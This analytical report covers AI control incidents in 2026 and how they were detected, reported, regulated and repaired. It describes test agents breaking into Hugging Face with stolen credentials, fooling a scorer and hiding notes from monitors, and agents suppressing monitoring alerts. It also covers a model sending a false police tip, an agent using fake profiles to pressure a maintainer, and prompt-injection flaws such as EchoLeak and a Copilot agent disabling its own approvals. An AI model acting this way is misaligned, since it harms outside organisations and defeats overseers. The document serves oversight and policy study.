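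Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's security team had logged more than 17,000 attack events and tried to analyse them with leading commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the analysis because the logs contained attack commands, so the team switched to a freely downloadable model that it could run on its own machines.

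On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents were still attacking. Nobody yet connected this with the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again, and it confirmed that its intruder had taken some of the same credentials.

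OpenAI learned that it was responsible seven days after the attack ended and 55 days after 26 May, when agents reached the internet and OpenAI's own staff were beginning to notice. Tracing the cause took only about one of the last seven days, once somebody was looking. Nearly all the time OpenAI could have saved was in detection, specifically in getting what one team had seen to people with the authority to stop the tests.

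The Record doubted whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analysed it first. OpenAI later said that its staff had found the stolen credentials themselves, which makes it somewhat more likely that the company would have identified the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure still let both companies recognise at once that they were investigating the same event.

### What OpenAI changed

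OpenAI started shutting systems down before its role became public. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the service that the agents had abused from the test environment and initially cut off all outbound network access for similar work. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every workload using that family of research models, though it found one more copy running and stopped it on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

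The longer-term changes came in August. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published its technical report eight days later.

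OpenAI also required stronger sandboxes and extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the work if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under such a rule, anyone who wanted to keep the test running on 27 June would have had the burden of proof. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping, so its changes address an agent's incentive to breach security as well as its ability to do so.

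OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the breach at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has also called the delays to its research costly, and they may well have cost it more than the investigation did.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but not a very demanding check, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitoring better at spotting this sort of behaviour. A better check is whether it catches the next, different failure. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many of its other agents before July but had not applied the method to these tests, so much of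 the improvement came from using an existing safeguard more widely.

In its announcement of 18 August, OpenAI gave both the breach and the abilities of Astra, a forthcoming model, as reasons for slowing down. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the resulting delay and OpenAI's statement that Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI might have adopted some of the August safeguards that month even if its agents had not breached Hugging Face.

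It is also unclear whether the breach influenced OpenAI's decision to abandon the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters (2026) reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The trouble staying within authorised tasks resembles what went wrong in July, and in August OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence that its models behave well, so the breach may have contributed indirectly. But a model with those faults might have failed under the old standards too, and the reporting does not establish that the breach was the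 cause. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

It is unclear whether the changes will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who welcomed the pause as a possible model for handling safety concerns. According to the article, market pressure will influence how long such efforts continue, and several senior safety staff had recently left. OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact with METR and Redwood during the review of the breach. The company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

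### Other third parties

The search for similar failures found many more. In late July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to report that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 third parties, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

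These figures count different things, so the attack did not turn out to be 25 times larger than OpenAI first thought. The 100 notices cover misbehaviour by its models in general, including cases in which a model got past a third party's security controls and some in which it may only have made a website harder for others to reach. In July OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

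The notices are still an important part of the correction, because an organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot check what the intruder touched or fix the vulnerability. Any of the 100 that had not noticed by themselves had to wait until OpenAI went back through its records, which it might not have done without the attack on Hugging Face.

### Letters, subpoenas and lawsuits

Fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania, were among the first officials to act. Stan (2026) reported their letter on 4 August in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could run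 them safely. OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym 15 days earlier. The demand to keep records was probably more useful than the demand to stop the tests, since companies that expect a lawsuit can be tempted to write less down and delete more.

Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. Its attorney general announced it in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. One is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's model testing. Another is for documents that would show all the losses anyone suffered from the July intrusion.

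A subpoena can reveal facts that a company would prefer to leave out of its own report, though it does not itself make a sandbox stronger. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, and that METR and Redwood's assignment covered only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the test continue. If officials obtain the records behind that decision, other developers could learn from them too.

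The inquiries multiplied in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO, described an investigation by California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Bonta already had some leverage over the company through a binding agreement he signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, but these had not prevented the breach. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. On 30 September the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Bonta served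 a subpoena the next day.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the suit meritless.

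California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 126 days after the attack ended. The lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, which raises doubts about how far the new safeguards can be trusted.

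OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI is partly right, since other developers have had control incidents too, but their failures don't explain why it let the test continue on 27 June. If the problem is common to the industry, a ruling against one company will fix only part of it, and the rest will depend on whether competitors change their practices without being sued.

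### How far the case can be generalised

When OpenAI shut down the tests on 20 July, no court had ordered it to do anything, and the public did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Neither a court order nor public reaction can therefore explain the shutdown. Fear of later lawsuits may still have mattered, since OpenAI involved outside lawyers in its response and hired technical experts to assist them. By August the company was dealing with the headlines, the attorneys general and Astra's abilities at the same time, so it is much harder to tell which led to the training pause.

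OpenAI could also act quickly because the failure arose in internal testing. It could switch off a research model without cutting off paying customers, which it could not have done with ChatGPT. But products usually have more safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The July attack is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often agents in ordinary use will break into other companies.

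Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It is an AI company, and its security team could use a model running on its own machines to reconstruct thousands of automated actions. A small business or school would be much less likely to manage that, and might not notice the intrusion.

Direct losses appear to have been modest. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and the company worked with OpenAI on the investigation. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave if angry victims claimed billions of dollars from it.

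The breach caused little direct damage but drew extreme publicity. The National (2026) described international headlines within days of OpenAI's announcement, and a member of Congress called the incident "extremely alarming". It also prompted a letter from 15 states, which is rare for a security failure that does so little direct damage. The attention probably helps explain why so many officials opened inquiries so quickly. They may respond more slowly to the next such breach if the public has become used to these incidents.

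## Whether failures are detected and reported

The Hugging Face breach attracted attention because the victim noticed it and published an account, but many failures have no such victim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications on the live State Department website, one in May 2026 and nineteen in August. Even if someone noticed the first application, no fix came in time to prevent the rest. Customers, courts, insurers and regulators can respond only to failures that somebody has recorded.

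### Three delays in one false police tip

There are three delays between a failure and public knowledge of it. The developer or deployer has to detect the failure, then tell the people affected, and then someone has to tell the public. Another Anthropic test makes it possible to measure all three delays.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing sample tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.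 The date comes from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

| Delay | Dates (2026) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Detection to notice | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| Notice to public knowledge | 7 to 9 October | 2 days |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Late detection and late reporting need different remedies. If a law had required Anthropic to notify the police within 72 hours of detection, they would have heard six days sooner, after 75 days instead of 81. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by up to 72 days.

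No detective saw the tip, because the department's system marked it as spam. Otherwise, officers could have spent more than eleven weeks looking for a witness who did not exist. Marking it as spam also left Anthropic as the only party likely to discover the mistake.

The nine days before notice mattered less to the repair than to the people affected, who may have damage of their own to look for. Anthropic could start changing its tests as soon as it found the problem, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The public still knows less than the agencies do, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

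Detection is slow partly because there are so many records to read. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs after the Hugging Face breach, and at ten minutes each, one person would need about 12 working years to read that many. Developers therefore use other AI systems as monitors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely on these monitors almost entirely. Federal guidance published that month advises against relying on AI monitors alone. A monitor may overlook the same things as the model it watches, and it can only flag behaviour that someone has asked it to look for or that it recognises as odd.

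### What companies must report, and how soon

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no general US law requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws apply to some of the consequences of such behaviour. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Publicly traded companies must also disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but a false police tip would trigger neither duty.

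California was the first state to write a reporting duty specifically for the most capable models. Its SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "critical safety incident" as any one of four events:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
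- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

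*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. This is unsurprising given the statute's wording, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth ground can apply to an event that harms nobody, and it requires deception aimed at the developer's own controls. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer and passed notes through a service meant for something else. It is arguable whether that qualifies, and the state would also have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

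New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's framework and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The shorter deadline does little for events below the reporting threshold, and a similar definition of an incident would probably exclude much the same events as California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It covers death and serious harm to health, but also serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify EU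 authorities about Hugging Face.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
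| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or August 2028 (systems built into regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | 4 business days after the company judges it material | In force, listed companies only |
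| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Announced in October 2026; no stated penalty |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None fixed | Voluntary |

The White House's demand is the broadest and the least settled. According to Hoefer, a few days after making it, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report. Until that process exists, companies that want to comply have to guess what counts as an incident.

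The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA offers the most useful definitions. The limits that an agent breaches in a control incident may be "explicit or implicit", and the breach need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, it would be a near miss if an agent found a working password to an outside server but was cut off before it could log in. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had not written a rule against submitting forms, but it clearly did not want its model to invent evidence in a murder inquiry. The false tip therefore breached an implicit limit, which made it a control incident and not a near miss, even though the spam filter prevented harm.

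The guidance recommends that companies coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. It also recommends that they set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, which would help any organisation that finds an unexplained agent on its servers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists remaining work, including how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

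US experience with ordinary cyber incidents suggests that a binding federal rule on reporting AI incidents would take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The responsible agency missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule and then expected to finish in September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). In November the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

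More reporting rules do not necessarily produce more knowledge. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites the federal government's finding that 22 agencies have cyber reporting requirements and only three accept another agency's form. He argues that governments should first decide what a report is for, because the purpose determines both the deadline and the questions. An agency needs a few facts within hours to warn other possible victims, but a careful account of why a developer's staff ignored an alert could reasonably take weeks. India requires notice within six hours, which could be enough for a warning but is far too short for a careful account.

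### GovAI's critique and its seven recommendations

GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached and government evaluators. These failures did not come to light through mandatory reporting, although several jurisdictions already required it. OpenAI did report in the EU, but the rules there did not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

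The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports.
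7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

Covering training and internal use would probably make the biggest difference, since the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip all happened in tests. Better attribution would also help victims directly. Hugging Face stopped the attack a week before anyone could tell it whose agents were responsible.

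Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to design. An agent that runs thousands of tasks may attempt blocked actions many times a day. If each attempt requires a report, officials will receive more than they can read, and companies will fill in the forms carelessly. If companies report only what they consider serious, the most complacent will report least. Severity scores, which the federal guidance recommends, could help by separating a single blocked attempt from an agent that keeps trying for a week, but somebody outside the company would need to check the scoring.

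None of the seven recommendations requires companies to look for failures. A reporting duty that starts on discovery can even give a company a reason not to look, because if it doesn't search its logs, it won't find anything in them to report. Preserving data reduces this problem somewhat, since an investigator can later establish what the company could have found.

### What the counts leave out

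Anthropic first searched for incidents after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had used basic techniques to break into real organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July.

That is one incident in about 47,000 runs, but it is not the rate at which Claude models misbehave, because the review looked for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police had internet access by design, so its action was a different kind of failure and took another two months to find. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed a further case. According to a letter from the Office of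 Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project to solve a test. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer.

A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing contractor, Irregular, had seen anything unusual before 23 July, whether anyone kept the network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic had not answered the first question when Casar's office asked it in August. The answers matter because a company that had no logs needs to start keeping them, but that would not solve the problem if its staff saw the traffic and ignored it.

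Other counts are much larger. Axios reported in September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. These numbers need not conflict, because an event under review may turn out to be harmless, and one escape can generate hundreds of suspicious records if someone counts each agent or connection separately.

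Public databases have a different bias. The AI Incident Database collects cases submitted by journalists, researchers and users, so it contains failures that people outside a company can see. A chatbot that insults a customer in public is likely to appear there, but an agent that reads the wrong files unnoticed is not. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 1,130 incidents from the database, up to December 2024, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the 264 AI companies in its sample. Most of the public incidents concerned harmful or false content. The other 217 companies may still have had failures.

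For the same reason, a rising count does not show that systems are getting less safe. Suppose agents cause 1,000 control incidents a year and developers detect 5% of them. The public record lists 50. If better monitoring raises detection to 20% while the true number falls to 500, the record lists 100, and incidents appear to have doubled. Similarly, a company that lists more incidents than another may just have better monitors. For a count to be useful, the developer would also have to state how many runs it examined, what it looked for and how many planted failures its monitors caught in a trial.

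### Whether outside researchers can report flaws

Outside researchers can find a flaw before it causes an incident, which removes most of the delay. Software companies encourage them with disclosure policies, which explain how to report a flaw, and bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI, excluding businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website.

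Of the companies studied, 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. 17% made clear which AI problems they would accept, 44% took reports but didn't mention AI, and 39% either rejected AI reports or had no channel. Model developers usually had the clearest policies. Companies that build applications on those models typically didn't mention AI, although an attacker's instructions can reach a customer's email or bank account through those applications.

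Coverage also varied widely by type of flaw. Among the policies that dealt with AI, 90% covered model theft and 71% covered prompt injection, but only 27% covered jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and 17% covered false answers. A practical reason is that a company can reproduce the theft of a password and fix the flaw that allowed it, but can do much less with a report that its model sometimes makes things up. Still, when a policy excludes jailbreaks, nobody is obliged to consider a report of a dangerous one. The sample is from 2025, so some of these companies may have improved their policies since.

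A researcher who finds one channel for reporting a flaw may need to use several. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients rarely passed reports on, even though the same trick often works on models from several developers. The paper's remedy is a single form that can send one report to many developers, coordinators and databases. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary feedback to work reasonably well, both contributed to the project. A common form makes it easier to report a flaw, but the recipient still has to fix it. Piao and colleagues note that an earlier team reported a text-encoding attack to several commercial providers, and that most had not fixed it when the team published.

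Companies and researchers also disagree about how far a test may go. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, and could reach salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

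Both could be partly right. A company has good reason to forbid strangers from opening its customers' records, whatever their motives. But a researcher who stops on gaining access cannot show how much a criminal, who would not stop there, could reach, and the company may then rate the flaw as minor. A sensible rule might let the researcher stop at that point and require the company to investigate further and report what it finds, though the researcher would have to trust the company to do so. The intrusion did at least warn Anthropic of the flaw, and it did much less harm than a criminal would have done.

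### Evidence from data-breach notification laws

In 2003, California became the first US state to require companies to notify people of data breaches, and other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing to test whether disclosure reduces harm. It compared how the rate of identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission changed between 2002 and 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not. This method controlled for fixed differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given period.

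They estimated that a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In a state where breaches led to 1,000 thefts a year, that would mean about 61 fewer. An earlier version of the study, which used data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, applied a different statistical method to data from 2005 to 2017 and also concluded that the laws slightly reduced identity theft.

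The true effect could be somewhat larger than these estimates. A company that operates nationally may improve its security everywhere once one large state passes a law, which would reduce theft in states without laws too. People who receive a warning letter may also be more likely to notice a theft and complain about it, which would raise the number of reported thefts in states with laws. But states that passed laws early may have been taking other steps against fraud at the same time, in which case the estimates could be too high.

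These studies measure one harm, and they cannot easily separate the two ways breach notification laws might work. A person who receives a letter can freeze their credit, and a company can improve its security to avoid having to send letters. Only better security corrects the original weakness. Other companies also learn very little from breach letters about what went wrong, so the findings do not show how well a technical report to other AI developers would work. They do suggest that a duty to notify victims will produce a modest improvement on its own.

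### Candid reports as evidence in court

A useful incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. As Hoefer points out, the same details are valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude from this that the developer's next report should include less detail.

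*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found from interviews across the industry that lawyers managing ordinary data breaches often discourage investigators from writing down their findings, so that plaintiffs cannot obtain them. The company's own security staff may then never see a full account of what went wrong. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, but they may still admit a document explaining why the repair was necessary.

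A safe harbour would reduce the penalty for reporting a failure. US aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension if it did not involve an accident or a crime. A US law similarly protects companies that share information about cyber threats. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for ten years. That law mainly covers sharing signs of an attacker, such as a malicious address, and it offers little protection to a developer whose own agent was the attacker.

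The aviation scheme suits near misses well because nobody has suffered a loss, so nobody needs the report to claim compensation. It suits harmful incidents less well because the victim of a control incident may have no evidence except what the developer discloses. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not know that a machine had written to them until Anthropic told them. If the law kept such reports out of court entirely, it could leave victims with a right to sue but without the evidence to use it. It would also weaken the prospect of damages, which is supposed to make companies careful.

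A narrower bargain would fully protect near-miss reports. After a harmful incident, it would reduce regulators' fines for companies that report promptly, but leave victims free to use the facts. Some companies would still say as little as possible about harmful incidents. Penalties for late or incomplete reports would encourage them to disclose more, but only if someone can discover the omission, which again depends on the logs. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted already support better information sharing in principle, ranking it second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth for cost-effectiveness. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours seems right, since nobody yet knows how much more AI companies would disclose in return for protection.

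## Whether known flaws can be repaired before attackers use them

How quickly a company can act on a known flaw depends on the kind of flaw. A programmer can remove an ordinary software bug, such as the missing email check that Meta blamed for the Instagram hacks, by correcting the code. Prompt injection is much harder to deal with because no particular line of code is wrong.

### Why prompt injection has no patch

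SQL injection, an older attack on databases, shows the difference. A careless website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. A site that always sends the command and the text separately is immune to this attack, however skilled the attacker, because the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but they can't guarantee that it will. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that there may never be a complete fix, and advised companies to limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

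The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the agent fewer permissions. Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent becomes dangerous when it can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Data theft requires all three, so removing any one of them prevents it. But an email assistant is much less useful without these abilities, because its job is to read private mail, open messages from strangers and send replies.

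Engineers can also keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system with two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads the emails or web pages but cannot use any tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary software also checks each action against rules about where data may go. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, a fairly small drop from the 84% completed by an unprotected agent. However, hidden text can still make a summary false, and the design works poorly for requests such as "do what my landlord's email asks", where the plan has to come from the untrusted text.

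A third defence is to have a person approve each important action. If a coding agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to judge properly, the reviewer has 25 minutes of dull work a day. Nearly every request is harmless, so many reviewers will soon approve them without reading. Reviewers may also rely on the agent's description of the action, which the attacker's text may have influenced.

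### How often attacks still succeed

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions and use filters to screen what the models read. These defences leave models more useful, but they only lower the odds that an attack succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Their inventors had mostly reported that almost no attacks got through, but attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

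Anthropic's November 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5 show that prompt injection succeeds much more often when attackers can retry. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but attackers succeeded in about a third of cases with ten attempts and about 63% with 100. If the attempts had each carried an independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so the model must have been much harder to fool in some situations than in others. Newer models probably resist better. But even at a 1% success rate, a criminal who sent the same message to 100,000 people whose assistants read their email would get about 1,000 of those assistants to follow its instructions.

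### Flaws in deployed assistants

Vendors can still repair specific flaws that make prompt injection harmful, and they often do so within months. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email and leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found further problems and finished the repair in May. It said no customers had been affected.

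| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Leak through diagrams, Microsoft 365 Copilot | August 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Disabled approvals, GitHub Copilot | June 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |

Microsoft had closed one route for leaking data, but Copilot still read strangers' emails alongside its user's questions. Two months after EchoLeak's publication, another researcher, Adam Logue, reported that hidden instructions could make the same product leak data through links in diagrams. Microsoft removed those links. Each repair fixed one instance of the problem and left attackers with one fewer way to get data out.

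Rehberger reported a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding agent that was supposed to ask before running commands but could edit the settings file that controlled whether it had to ask. An injected instruction could therefore make it turn off the approval requirement. Microsoft fixed this flaw. The same month, Rehberger published flaws in more than a dozen other AI products. Several had similar weaknesses, so Microsoft's fix had evidently not protected them.

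Some vendors decide not to repair a flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* (2026), Anthropic declined to fix one in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Claude operate programs on the user's computer. The security firm LayerX had shown that a malicious calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. Anthropic argued that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. No patch could make Claude immune to malicious text, but the decision leaves the risk with users, many of whom won't realise that a calendar invitation can be dangerous.

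Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer at once, whereas the GitHub Copilot fix reached programmers only when they updated the software on their machines. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to repair because their developers can't recall old copies, and a new release doesn't replace the modified versions people may have built. The owners of those copies can still restrict what their agents may do without waiting for the developer.

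### More flaws found, and more exploited

The large counts of flaws and repairs in 2026 mostly concern ordinary software bugs. These bugs also matter for AI systems, because AI companies run on ordinary software. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown bugs of this kind to enter Hugging Face's systems.

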